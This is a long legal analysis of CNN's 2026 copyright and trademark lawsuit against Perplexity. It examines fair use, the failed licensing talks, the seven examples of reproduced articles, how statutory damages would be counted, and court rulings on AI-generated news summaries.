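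A company can know that a publisher objects and still believe that its copying is lawful. Perplexity had maintained since 2024 that its use of news was fair. If that belief was reasonable, continuing after a demand letter would not by itself make any infringement wilful. Perplexity was also not obliged to answer the letter, and although its silence looks bad, it is not an admission.

CNN's account also leaves unclear whether it blocked PerplexityBot during the negotiations. CNN says it had blocked the crawler "both before and after" them. If CNN lifted the block in October, some of the copies in Perplexity's index could date from weeks when Perplexity had reason to think it was allowed to crawl the site. CNN says it has never permitted Perplexity to use its content for generative AI. The term sheet and the server logs for those weeks would be better evidence than either side's summary.

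The letter has also become less useful to CNN's claim of contributory infringement. When CNN sent it in December 2025, it could have supported that claim by showing that Perplexity knew what its users were doing. Since *Cox v. Sony*, CNN needs evidence of intent instead.

### Whether the failed deal weakens a fair use defence

Knobbe Martens argue that the failed negotiations "could doom" a fair use defence. They expect a judge or jury to have less sympathy for a company that sought a licence, recognised the value of the content and then used it without permission. They also think the negotiations could show that a market exists for such licences, which would help CNN on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work.

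The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994) is an obstacle to the argument about bad faith. The case concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman." In July 1989, the group's manager offered the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, full credit and a fee. Acuff-Rose refused, and the group released its version anyway. The Court declined to count the request against the group, reasoning that a fair use needs no permission and that someone who believes a use is fair may still offer to pay to avoid a lawsuit.

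Perplexity can make the same point about its term sheet. It can also argue that it had a reason to sign even if it was sure that its existing use of CNN's work was lawful. Comet Plus would have given subscribers access to paywalled articles, and although fair use may excuse a copy, it does not oblige CNN to open its paywall. Knobbe Martens also assume that Perplexity sought the licence, but CNN says only that the two companies negotiated, not who approached whom.

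However, *Campbell* does not make the failed negotiations count in Perplexity's favour. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Manhattan court considered a service that recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let clients search for and watch clips. Fox had refused TVEyes's request for a licence. The law firm Finnegan quotes the court as concluding that the failure to reach a deal "does not give TVEyes the right to copy" Fox's material without paying.

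CNN's argument about a market is stronger, but it faces an old objection. If a court counts the licence fee that a copyright owner did not receive as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, because every unlicensed user has failed to pay a fee. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the user owed a fee. Nobody has to pay for a fair use, and whether the use was fair is what the court is trying to decide.

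Courts have dealt with this by limiting which lost fees count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the same appeals court considered only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. An oil company had photocopied scientific articles for its researchers, and publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case about training an LLM on books, Judge Vince Chhabria in California held that lost fees for a transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, do not count at all. Knobbe Martens acknowledge that some courts have refused to recognise a market for AI licences.

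The stricter approach is harder to reconcile with *TVEyes*. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc* (2018), the appeals court accepted that the service had a transformative purpose but still rejected fair use, because TVEyes gave clients virtually all the Fox content they wanted and deprived Fox of revenue. A judge in Manhattan can therefore give weight to lost licence fees even if she finds an answer engine transformative. *Campbell* also helps Perplexity less here than it does on bad faith. The Supreme Court observed in that case that authors rarely license mockery of their own work, so a parody usually deprives them of no licence fees, whereas CNN regularly licenses its journalism.

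Evidence of a market is valuable to CNN, but its own term sheet may not be the best evidence. The deal collapsed partly over answers, so it does not show that the two companies could have agreed on a price for them. Perplexity's completed deals with other publishers are stronger evidence, and CNN cites them as an admission that a market exists. Under Comet Plus, Perplexity offered to pay for citations in answers and for its assistant's use of articles. Both normally involve giving a publisher's text to an LLM, which is close to the use CNN challenges in Count I.

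Perplexity could reply that its partners were selling access to paywalled articles, while CNN leaves much of its website open, or that it paid them for goodwill, as it said of its 2024 programme. The first reply is somewhat persuasive for the open pages, but less so for the paywalled articles that CNN says Perplexity also copied. The second is awkward because Perplexity promoted the scheme as fair pay for journalism, with an 80% share and the slogan "Publishers should settle for nothing less". Perplexity also has to be careful about playing down the CNN deal, because it answers one of the trademark claims by saying that CNN really was a launch partner.

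The term sheet could become more important if Perplexity's drafts and emails from October and November 2025 include a price for using CNN's articles in answers. CNN would then have a figure for what Perplexity was prepared to pay for a use it now argues requires no payment.

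## The complaint of 28 May 2026

The first 46 pages of the complaint cover CNN's journalism, Perplexity's technology and the alleged copying. CNN then makes five separate legal claims, called counts.

| Count | Claim | Statute cited | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Direct copyright infringement (inputs) | 17 U.S.C. § 106(1), the right to reproduce | Copying CNN's works into an index and feeding them to LLMs |
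| II | Direct copyright infringement (outputs) | 17 U.S.C. § 106(2), the right to adapt | Giving answers that contain or derive from CNN's works |
| III | Contributory and vicarious copyright infringement | 17 U.S.C. §§ 106(1)–(3), 106(5) and 501 | Inducing users to infringe through those answers, and profiting from it |
| IV | False designation of origin and trademark dilution | 15 U.S.C. § 1125 | Claiming a tie with CNN, and showing altered or invented text beside its name |
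| V | Trademark infringement | 15 U.S.C. § 1114 | Using CNN's registered marks with text CNN did not write |

All three copyright counts can apply to a single article. Perplexity may copy the article into the index and repeat it in an answer. If the court decides that the user made the copy in the answer, Perplexity may still be responsible for the user's infringement.

### The index and CNN's blocks

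CNN alleges that Perplexity gets CNN's stories through its own two declared crawlers and through other companies' crawlers and databases. In Count I, CNN claims that every copy made this way is an infringement, whether or not a user ever sees an answer based on it. CNN could therefore win Count I without proving anything about Perplexity's answers.

Much of what CNN says about the index comes from Perplexity's own publicity. The company has described an "exabyte-scale" index (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and a crawling operation that uses tens of thousands of processors. At that scale, Perplexity has very likely copied a news site as prominent as CNN's, but the figures do not show which CNN pages it holds.

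On that question CNN pleads almost everything "upon information and belief". It uses the phrase when alleging that Perplexity has used CNN's content since Perplexity's launch in 2022, that it scraped the content from CNN's platforms or obtained it through others, that it took as much as it could reach, and that it still uses undisclosed methods to gain access. Even on storage, CNN alleges in Count I only that Perplexity "may" retain the copies. Courts in New York accept this kind of pleading when the facts are in the defendant's hands, as the contents of Perplexity's index certainly are. That may be one reason Perplexity has not asked the judge to dismiss Count I.

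CNN states without qualification that it had blocked PerplexityBot, with reference to robots.txt, both before and after the failed licence talks of 2025, and that Perplexity still reaches its website "using PerplexityBot". If that is right, Perplexity's declared crawler is ignoring an instruction that the company says it obeys. CNN should be able to check this easily in its own server records, because PerplexityBot identifies itself to every server it visits. Yet CNN cites no log entries, dates or numbers of visits. Its evidence of evasion comes from tests that Knight, WIRED and Cloudflare ran on other websites. CNN does not say that it also blocked Perplexity-User.

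The best evidence in the complaint that Perplexity stores CNN's text comes from the Search API, which sends search results to customers' software. According to Perplexity's documentation, these results come from "a continuously refreshed index". In May 2026, the service returned long passages from three articles that CNN had published at the start of February. The simplest explanation is that Perplexity had stored them. That would be hard to reconcile with its promise in 2024 to keep the text of disallowed sites out of its index, since CNN says its block was in place again by then. Perplexity's software could, for example, have taken the text from another site that carries CNN's stories and does not block crawlers. That would be consistent with its promise about robots.txt, but would not show that it was entitled to copy the text.

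### The seven articles

CNN supports its output claims with seven examples, all from May 2026. In each, its lawyers print Perplexity's output beside the CNN article and mark the matching text in red.

| CNN article (2026) | Perplexity product | Prompt | Text returned, as CNN describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Rubio gives up a job title, 5 February | Chatbot, on the paid Pro plan | Asks for a deep analysis of one article from "a single reputable source" on the subject | Verbatim portions |
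| Overheating chemical tank in California, 24 May | Chatbot | Names neither CNN nor the article | Verbatim portions |
| Stephen Collinson on Trump's volatility, 9 February | Comet's assistant | Entered beside CNN's notice that the article requires a subscription | The entire article |
| Maryland governor Wes Moore, 1 February | Search API | Requests the article by name, according to Perplexity | Verbatim portions |
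| What comes next for Minneapolis, 2 February | Search API | Part of the headline | Substantial portions, verbatim |
| US allies visiting China, 2 February | Search API | Part of the headline | A substantial portion, verbatim |
| Stephen Collinson on the Jeffrey Epstein files, 4 February | Agent API | Asks for a "sentiment analysis" of the article | The entire article |

Only two of the examples come from Perplexity's main product, its chatbot, while four come from its APIs for software developers. The Agent API, the source of the Epstein example, lets a customer's program give a task to an LLM that can search the web. A developer might well want a sentiment analysis, an assessment of a text's tone, for thousands of articles at once, but this does not normally require reproducing the articles in full.

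CNN says Perplexity returned the whole article in two cases and parts of it in the other five. The written descriptions give no word counts, so "verbatim portions" could mean two sentences or twenty paragraphs. CNN also does not disclose how many prompts its side tried to get these seven examples. Six of the articles date from the first nine days of February and share a copyright registration number, so they are clearly not a random sample of CNN's work. The examples are good evidence that Perplexity's products can reproduce CNN's articles, but little evidence of how often this happens.

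Several of the prompts also steered the product towards a particular article. The Epstein prompt told it to try other approaches, without asking again, if it could not reach "a substantial chunk of the text". An ordinary user would be unlikely to write that. Pasting part of a headline is much more natural, and people often do it on search engines, though someone who has the headline is usually looking for that article.

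#### The chemical tank

The California example is the hardest for Perplexity to blame on a contrived prompt. CNN says the chatbot repeated passages from CNN's report even though nobody gave it the article's title or told it to use CNN. Someone worried about a relative in Orange County could have asked much the same question. The story was also only days old, and many readers come to CNN for fresh news.

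The example is more valuable to CNN than its length suggests, because if an ordinary question about the news can produce CNN's sentences, the judge has some reason to believe that other users have received them too. But CNN gives only one such example. Perplexity's records of users' questions and the answers they received would be far better evidence.

#### The paywalled article

CNN alleges that Comet's assistant gave a complete copy of Collinson's subscriber-only article on Trump to someone without a subscription. According to PPC Land, the screenshots show CNN's request to subscribe on one side of the screen and the text of the article on the other. The copy replaces what CNN was trying to sell. A reader who has just seen the request to subscribe has an obvious reason to ask the assistant for the article, so ordinary users could write such a prompt, not only lawyers preparing a lawsuit.

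CNN does not explain how the assistant obtained the text. Some paywalls send the whole article to the reader's browser and then cover it up. If CNN's works this way, Comet may have read what CNN's server had already delivered, and Perplexity could say that a user's own browser had read a page the user had opened. If CNN's paywall holds the text back until the reader logs in, Perplexity must have got it from somewhere else, perhaps from its own index. That would suggest that Perplexity keeps copies of articles CNN charges for.

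#### The refusal

When asked for the Epstein article, the free version of Perplexity declined to provide the full text and offered a detailed summary or a short excerpt. The Agent API, which charges customers per use, supplied the entire article. CNN concludes that Perplexity wilfully sells CNN's work "for a fee paid to Perplexity, but not to CNN".

CNN's comparison of the free version and the Agent API was not a controlled test. CNN says it asked the free version for the article itself, but asked the Agent API for an analysis and told it to keep trying. The wording could explain the different results as easily as the price. It is also unclear whether the refusal was Perplexity's policy, since LLM developers often train their models to decline such requests, and Perplexity uses models from several companies. CNN's point would be stronger if it had given both products the same prompt several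 times.

Even so, the refusal shows that Perplexity can answer a question about an article without providing the article itself. That helps CNN argue in Count III that Perplexity could prevent infringement and chooses not to. Perplexity's prices also reflect poorly on it. For half a cent, the price of one Search API request, a customer could receive most of an article that CNN had paid a reporter to write.

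#### From the examples to the counts

In Count II, CNN alleges that verbatim copies, summaries, abridgements and any other text derived from its articles all infringe its copyright, although all seven of its examples include verbatim text. It also says that Perplexity commits a separate violation each time it copies a work to produce an answer.

In Count III, CNN alleges that Perplexity encourages users to infringe. It cites unsolicited emails that promote the product for gathering news, and instructions that tell developers how to extract "more content for comprehensive analysis" through the Search API. CNN also alleges that Perplexity controls the whole process and gains subscribers by supplying good journalism. Count III names more rights than Count II, covering reproduction, distribution and public display as well as adaptation, so it better fits verbatim copies.

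### What the figure of 17,000 counts

News reports of the lawsuit led with the number of works, which is easy to misread. CNN says it owns registered copyrights in more than 17,000 articles and other digital items. It also alleges, "upon information and belief", that Perplexity has copied more than 17,000 "stories, videos, images, and other works". The figures match because CNN appears to have counted the works it had registered and alleged that Perplexity copied all of them.

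The figure therefore depends more on what CNN registered than on what Perplexity copied. The true number of copied works could be lower, if Perplexity's crawlers missed some, or much higher, because CNN has published for decades and the total excludes works it has not registered. Exhibit A lists the registered works, which Perplexity puts at "nearly twenty thousand" under nine registration numbers.

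Perplexity says that eight of the nine registrations contain the overwhelming majority of the works. PPC Land reports that most of the works fall under the ninth, TX 9-574-794, but that is probably a misunderstanding. CNN cites this number repeatedly because six of its seven examples fall under it.

The total also counts a 2,000-word investigation, a video and a photograph as one work each. CNN's examples are all written articles, and it describes no case of Perplexity copying a video or an image. An LLM's written answer can hardly reproduce a video, although it could reproduce a transcript. For videos and images, CNN will need evidence from the index itself.

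The gap between 17,000 works and seven examples matters more to the output claims than to the input claims. Perplexity says its index covers hundreds of billions of pages, so 17,000 would be a minute share of it, and a search of the company's records could confirm or refute the input allegation fairly quickly. An infringing answer, however, exists only if somebody asked a question that produced it. CNN asks the court to infer from seven examples, about 0.04% of the works, that Perplexity produces such answers from "all or virtually all" of them. CNN fairly points out that only Perplexity has the prompts and answers, but the inference is still a big one, since readers lose interest in most news stories within days and may never have asked Perplexity about thousands of the listed works.

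### What the works could be worth

CNN asks for actual damages, Perplexity's profits and statutory damages, but does not name a sum. Congress set the amounts for statutory damages so that a copyright owner need not prove the losses from an infringement. The owner can choose statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits at any time before final judgment. This option is attractive to publishers because it is very hard to show how many visits or subscriptions they lost to a particular answer.

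Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, "as the court considers just". The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copyright owner proves wilful infringement. The court may lower the minimum to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing, though Perplexity would struggle to prove this for anything it copied after CNN's letter of December 2025. A jury would normally decide the amount.

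If all 17,000 works count separately, the ordinary range of statutory damages runs from $12.75 million to $510 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $2.55 billion. That maximum exceeds the nearly $1.5 billion that CNN says Perplexity has raised in total. Juries rarely award the maximum across thousands of works, but a defendant considering a settlement has to take the possibility into account.

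Copyright law sets statutory damages per work, not per copy. If Perplexity copied an article into its index, added it to a thousand prompts and repeated it in a hundred answers, CNN could still collect only one award for that article. CNN's statement in Count II that each instance is "a separate violation" therefore would not multiply the damages. If CNN won completely on Count I, the output claims in Counts II and III would add no further awards. Perplexity therefore cannot remove the multi-billion-dollar figure from the case just by getting those two counts dismissed. The output claims could still lead a jury to award more for each work, and they would affect what an injunction forbids.

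### One compilation, one award

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act could limit CNN's statutory damages because it counts "all the parts of a compilation" as one work. A compilation is a work made by selecting and arranging existing material, such as an anthology or a newspaper issue. If each of CNN's nine registrations covers one compilation, CNN has nine works. Statutory damages would then range from $6,750 to a maximum of $1.35 million for wilful infringement.

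*Second Circuit Holds That an Album of Music Is a Compilation* (2011), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the Copyright Act defines a compilation but not a "work". Courts have therefore had to decide when an item within a larger whole counts as a separate work. The decisions that matter most to CNN come from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the district court in Manhattan.

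In *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993), a publisher had printed eight scripts from the television series in one book. The Second Circuit allowed eight awards because the producers had released the episodes separately. The continuing plot about who killed Laura Palmer did not make them a single work. In *WB Music v. RTV* (2006), the court allowed thirteen awards for thirteen songs. The infringer had put the songs together on albums, and nothing showed that the copyright owner had authorised a compilation.

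The result was different for two albums called *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*. Each contained ten songs, and a music wholesaler had sold digital copies without permission. The songwriters wanted forty awards, one for each song from each of two defendants. Wood (2010), in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc*, upheld only four, because the songwriters had chosen to issue albums. It made no difference that the wholesaler also sold the songs individually, or that each song might have had its own copyright. The four awards totaled $2,400.

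The songwriters had urged the court to adopt a test that several other federal appeals courts use, under which a part of a larger product counts separately if it has "independent economic value". Wood rejected the test because the statute makes no such exception. Courts in New York look at whether the copyright owner issued the works separately or as a unit.

This gives CNN a good argument. It publishes each article at its own web address and time, and many readers arrive from a search engine or a shared link without seeing the rest of the site. In those respects, an article is more like an episode of *Twin Peaks* than a track on an album. A later ruling on the file-sharing service LimeWire also helps CNN. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011), Judge Wood of the Southern District of New York held that record companies could recover separately for tracks they had issued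 individually, even if those tracks also appeared on albums. CNN can argue that it issues every article individually and that the website merely collects them.

In the complaint, CNN's lawyers quote its terms of use to show how carefully CNN protects its content. The terms state that "the entire contents of the Site are copyrighted as a collective work". Perplexity can use this sentence against CNN, because a collective work is a type of compilation and the sentence therefore supports the view that CNN issues a single product. CNN's subscription also supports that view, since it sells access to the service and not to one article at a time.

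Perplexity tried to move the Dow Jones case to California and failed, but on this issue it may be better off in New York. The appeals court for California is among those that use the independent economic value test, which would favor a publisher that licenses its articles.

### How CNN may have registered its articles

CNN's lawyers do not say what kind of registrations the company holds. The nine registrations cover 17,000 works, an average of almost 1,900 each, and the six articles that share a registration number all appeared in early February 2026. Both facts would fit a procedure that the Copyright Office created in July 2024 for frequently updated news websites.

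The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) lets a publisher register a site's updates for one calendar month with a single application and a $95 fee. The publisher need only submit a copy of the home page for each day with new material, not the articles themselves. The registration covers the collective work and any article, photograph or other contribution that the publisher fully owns and first published on the site. If CNN used this procedure for all nine registrations, it paid $855 to register works for which it could now claim up to $2.55 billion.

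The inexpensive registration has drawbacks in court. The Office does not check who owns each contribution, so CNN would have to prove ownership. The registration would not cover a photograph that CNN had licensed from an agency. CNN would also need its own archive to show what the site contained in a given month, since the Office receives only the home page.

The U.S. Copyright Office says that all parts of a collective work registered in this way count as one work for statutory damages, even if an infringer copies every article. Publishers objected before the rule took effect. The Copyright Alliance (2024), which represents copyright owners, argued that publishers should be able to recover for each article they own that has independent economic value. The Office stood by its reading and declined to discuss it further.

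That does not settle the question for CNN. The judge decides what the statute means, and under *Bryant* the answer depends on how the owner issued the works, not how it registered them. Separate copyrights could not turn an album into ten works, so a group application does not obviously turn 1,900 articles into one. Still, a judge may hesitate to let CNN register its site as a collective work for $95 and then deny that it is one.

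A single registration can cover many works, because the Copyright Office's procedure treats each update in a monthly group as a collective work. The number of works would depend on what counts as an update. If a court counted one update per day, nine months would contain about 270 works. The possible awards therefore vary greatly with the method of counting.

| Way of counting | Works | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
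|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article, video or image | 17,000 | $12.75 million | $510 million | $2.55 billion |
| One collective work a day for nine months (illustration) | 270 | $202,500 | $8.1 million | $40.5 million |
| Each registration | 9 | $6,750 | $270,000 | $1.35 million |

At the lowest count, statutory damages might not cover the cost of the lawsuit. CNN could then seek actual damages and Perplexity's profits instead, and the licence price the two companies discussed in 2025 could become important evidence of what CNN's work was worth.

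### Works registered late

The dates of the registrations could also reduce the total. Section 411 of the Copyright Act, which came up in the Dow Jones case, normally requires a copyright owner to wait until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to before suing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, an application has not been enough. CNN has tried to allow for this by extending Count I to registrations it files after the last one in Exhibit A, but the judge may require it to amend the complaint before she considers them.

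Section 412 is likely to affect more works. It denies statutory damages and attorney's fees for a published work if the infringement began before the work was registered, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. A publisher that registers late can still recover actual damages, but the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, says litigation costs so much that publishers cannot enforce their rights without statutory damages and fees.

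CNN published its article on Minneapolis on 2 February 2026. If Perplexity copied it that day, CNN had until early May to register it and keep its claim to statutory damages. If Perplexity copied a 2023 article when it was new and CNN registered it in 2025, CNN could not claim statutory damages even for copies made after the registration, because courts in New York generally treat repeated copying of a work by the same defendant as one continuing infringement.

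CNN alleges that Perplexity has used its content since 2022, and it quotes Srinivas saying that the company renews its material every few hours. Proving that Perplexity copied stories soon after publication would make CNN more dependent on having registered them promptly. The body of the complaint gives no registration dates. If the nine registrations cover recent months and CNN filed each of them on time, section 412 may not limit its remedies.

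Perplexity tells the court that all seven examples fall under registration TX 9-574-794, but CNN gives that number for only six and gives none for the seventh, the article on the chemical tank. If the registration is for a group of updates from February, it cannot include this article, which is from late May. CNN published the article only four days before it sued and may not have had time to register it.

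If so, CNN could not yet sue over the example that best represents an ordinary user's question. It could easily fix this by registering the story and then amending its complaint, as the Dow Jones publishers did with their ten late registrations. CNN had until late August to register the story and still qualify for statutory damages. Perplexity has not raised the issue and has little reason to, since it says in its own motion that the article is registered.

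### The injunction

CNN also asks the court to permanently bar Perplexity from "engaging in the unlawful conduct alleged herein". It does not request a preliminary injunction in the complaint, so Perplexity can carry on as before unless CNN wins or obtains one through a separate request. CNN also does not specifically ask the court to make Perplexity delete the copies it already has, although the Copyright Act allows such an order and CNN asks for any other relief the court thinks just.

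Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff that proves infringement gets an injunction only if it also shows that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an order and that an order would not harm the public interest. CNN will presumably argue that lost readers and weakened subscriptions are hard to measure in money. Perplexity can reply that CNN licenses its work and was discussing a price last year, which suggests that money would be adequate. It may also argue that people benefit from being able to find the news.

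An injunction could be worth more to CNN than damages. Its value does not depend on whether the court counts 17,000 works or nine, and Perplexity would have to negotiate to use CNN's stories again. But the judge could not just repeat CNN's wording, because federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order to stop copying pages from CNN's own web addresses would be fairly easy to obey and check, but it would not cover CNN stories that Perplexity finds on other companies' sites. To obey an order that covered those too, Perplexity would have to recognise CNN's text wherever it appeared.

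## "You can't copyright facts": where reporting ends and protected prose begins

On the day CNN sued, Perplexity's chief communications officer, Jesse Dwyer, told reporters, "You can't copyright facts." According to SiliconANGLE's *CNN sues Perplexity alleging 'massive' copyright infringement* (2026), a CNN spokesperson argued that Perplexity "should not be able to steal from entities that create the original content" it exploits. The spokesperson also called journalism "frequently dangerous and expensive to produce" and said commercial operators "can and must pay to make use of it".

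Knobbe Martens conclude that Dwyer's sentence "fails to address the substance of CNN's claims", which is a fair criticism when applied to the seven examples. But Count II also covers summaries, which may contain only facts. For those that do, Dwyer's sentence could be a complete defence.

### What *Feist* left free

In *Feist*, a small Kansas telephone company called Rural Telephone refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist copied the listings anyway, including a few that Rural had invented to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and Rural had shown no originality by putting them in alphabetical order. Rural's labour in collecting them made no difference, because "the primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors".

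The danger and expense that CNN cites in its statement may be good reasons for a society to find a way to pay for journalism, but under *Feist* they do not strengthen a copyright claim.

Under *Feist*, an author who selects and arranges facts with a little creativity owns that selection and arrangement. Others may repeat the facts but "not the precise words used to present them". Michael Goodyear, an associate professor at New York Law School whom PPC Land quotes from CNET's coverage of CNN's suit, thinks even short news articles would typically meet the low standard of originality. CNN should therefore have little trouble showing that its articles are protected by copyright, but it is harder to determine how much of each article the copyright covers.

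The leading New York authority on news summaries is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). The plaintiff was Nikkei, the Japanese publisher that is now suing Perplexity in Tokyo. Comline sold English "abstracts" of Japanese news stories, many of them nearly direct translations, and the Second Circuit found that most of the abstracts before it infringed. It found no infringement where Comline had reported the facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing". It also found that a short abstract that took about a fifth of an article did not infringe, but refused to make that a rule because a court cannot decide infringement by counting words.

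### One paragraph, three answers

Consider an invented news paragraph:

> The last ferry to Harrow Island left on Tuesday with eleven passengers, two dogs and a piano. The county voted 5–2 last month to end the 94-year-old service, which lost $1.3 million last year. The island's 212 residents now depend on a mail plane that flies only when the fog feels like lifting. "We're a rumour now," said Ida Marsh, who runs the island's one shop.

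A user asks an answer engine whether it is still possible to reach the island. The engine retrieves the article and might give the bare facts:

Yes, but only by air. The county has ended the ferry service, which lost $1.3 million last year, and the last boat ran on Tuesday. A mail plane still serves the island's 212 residents when the weather is clear.

It might instead paraphrase closely:

> The last ferry to Harrow Island left on Tuesday carrying eleven passengers, two dogs and a piano. County officials voted 5–2 last month to scrap the 94-year-old route, which lost $1.3 million last year. The 212 islanders must now rely on a mail plane that flies only when the fog is in the mood to lift. Ida Marsh, who owns the only shop, said the island had become "a rumour".

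Or it might repeat the first three sentences word for word and add a link.

The publisher must first prove actual copying, meaning that the engine's text came from the article. Retrieval makes this easier than usual, because the company's records may show which documents the LLM received. Courts in New York then judge substantial similarity as a "more discerning" observer would, comparing only the parts that copyright protects.

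That observer would have to ignore most of the ferry story. The date, the vote, the loss and the number of residents are facts. So are the dogs and the piano, however charming, because they were on the boat. Marsh's remark is her expression, not the reporter's. Courts also do not protect wording that the facts more or less dictate, such as the statement that a county voted 5–2. This leaves the reporter's phrasing, especially the fog that "feels like lifting", and the choice and order of the details, from the odd cargo at the start to the shopkeeper at the end.

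The bare-facts answer copies none of this. It starts from the user's question, puts the facts in its own order and leaves out the piano. The publisher would lose even if the records proved that the LLM had used no other source, and even if the answer satisfied the user, who never opened the article.

The verbatim answer copies the article's phrasing and most of its arrangement. Linking to the article does not excuse this, because crediting an author is not a defence to infringement. Perplexity could still argue that three sentences are too small a part of a long article to count as infringement, or that copying them is fair use.

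The close paraphrase is the hardest to judge. It changes a few words in every sentence, but it keeps the reporter's sequence and sentence structure and reworks the joke about the fog. Under *Nihon*, a judge would probably leave the question to a jury. A lawsuit based on one such paragraph would be weak, but forty in a row would make it strong.

Copyright protection also depends on the type of article. A breaking report on an overheating chemical tank consists largely of facts in a conventional order, so a paraphrase may take little that CNN owns. Two of CNN's seven examples are political analyses by Stephen Collinson, which contain more of the writer's own selection and phrasing. Anyone may still repeat his opinions, because copyright does not protect ideas either.

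### How courts have treated AI summaries

Three rulings from the Manhattan court bear directly on the issue, though all came on motions to dismiss and none binds Judge Preska.

The ruling that most favours Perplexity came on 4 April 2025 in the news publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. One plaintiff, the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, claimed that ChatGPT infringed by producing "abridgements" of its articles. Judge Sidney Stein found that these were not substantially similar to the articles as a matter of law, because texts do not infringe "when their only similarity concerns general or underlying facts and ideas". He allowed the claims over "regurgitations", which repeat an article's text, to proceed. In a comment on McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that this greatly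 reduces the number of outputs in dispute, because chatbots summarise articles far more often than they repeat them.

Stein reached the opposite result for novels on 27 October 2025. A group of authors had objected to ChatGPT's summaries of their books, including George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the books because they condensed the plot, characters and setting. OpenAI had cited Stein's April ruling on news summaries in its defense. He answered in a footnote that the news summaries had "merely summarized non-copyrightable elements" and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

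The distinction is sound as far as it goes. Martin invented the events of his novel, so a list of them contains his expression, whereas CNN did not invent the evacuation in Orange County. But the legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, calls the October ruling a "fundamental assault" on the line between idea and expression in fiction, because it suggests that even short plot summaries probably infringe unless they are fair use. If an appeals court accepted that criticism, publishers would find it even harder to object to summaries of news.

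The third ruling, from 13 November 2025, is more useful to CNN. Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Forbes, The Guardian and Condé Nast, had sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models can retrieve web pages as Perplexity's product does. They alleged that Command produced "substitutive summaries", which give readers enough of an article to replace it. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss that theory, arguing that its summaries put facts into new sentences.

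In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, McMahon (2025) accepted that Cohere was free to republish the facts. Of the publishers' 75 examples, 50 allegedly included verbatim copies and the other 25 allegedly mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In one, a user asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", and Cohere's Command model allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes. McMahon found the allegations sufficient for a jury to consider. The publishers also alleged that Command imitated the articles' organisation and style, which matters for paraphrases. Cohere argued, citing *Nihon*, that copying around 20% of an article is generally too little to infringe, but McMahon replied that the *Nihon* court had expressly declined to set such a threshold.

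The facts were too different for this to be read as a ruling that news summaries can infringe, and so as a rejection of Stein's approach. Cohere had used the words of Stein's April ruling to describe its summaries as differing in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure", and McMahon rejected the description because the examples did not fit it. She did not say that a summary that did fit would infringe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) calls Cohere's argument "almost frivolous" given such examples, and suggests that the company may have meant only the summaries that were not verbatim. The ruling leaves those summaries largely untested.

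### The evidence due in 2026

Both disputes have since moved towards summary judgment, in which a judge decides claims without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Motions in the Cohere case are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). OpenAI filed its motion in the news cases on 4 September. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers have urged the court to reject it, warning that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

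OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains a longer version of Dwyer's argument. "Nobody owns facts," its lawyers write, giving examples such as the battery life of a new iPhone. They apply the point to Browse, which searches the web for ChatGPT and so resembles Perplexity's product more closely than a model working from its training alone. They also tell Stein that he has already rejected the publishers' claim over factual summaries. Their description is broad, since he ruled on one plaintiff's examples, but it is right about his reasoning.

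The brief includes evidence of how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' works verbatim, and CNN's case still lacks comparable evidence about Perplexity. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of verbatim repetition, or 0.00012%. OpenAI says that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates, and that the longest passages identified in the two analyses it cites were 29 and 43 words.

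Such figures would badly weaken an output claim, but they are weak evidence about Perplexity. The percentage is of all conversations, including the many unrelated to news, and it excludes close paraphrases. Perplexity also relies on retrieval, which makes copying easier, and its products can repeat far more than 43 words if CNN's two full-length examples are accurate.

### "Hot news"

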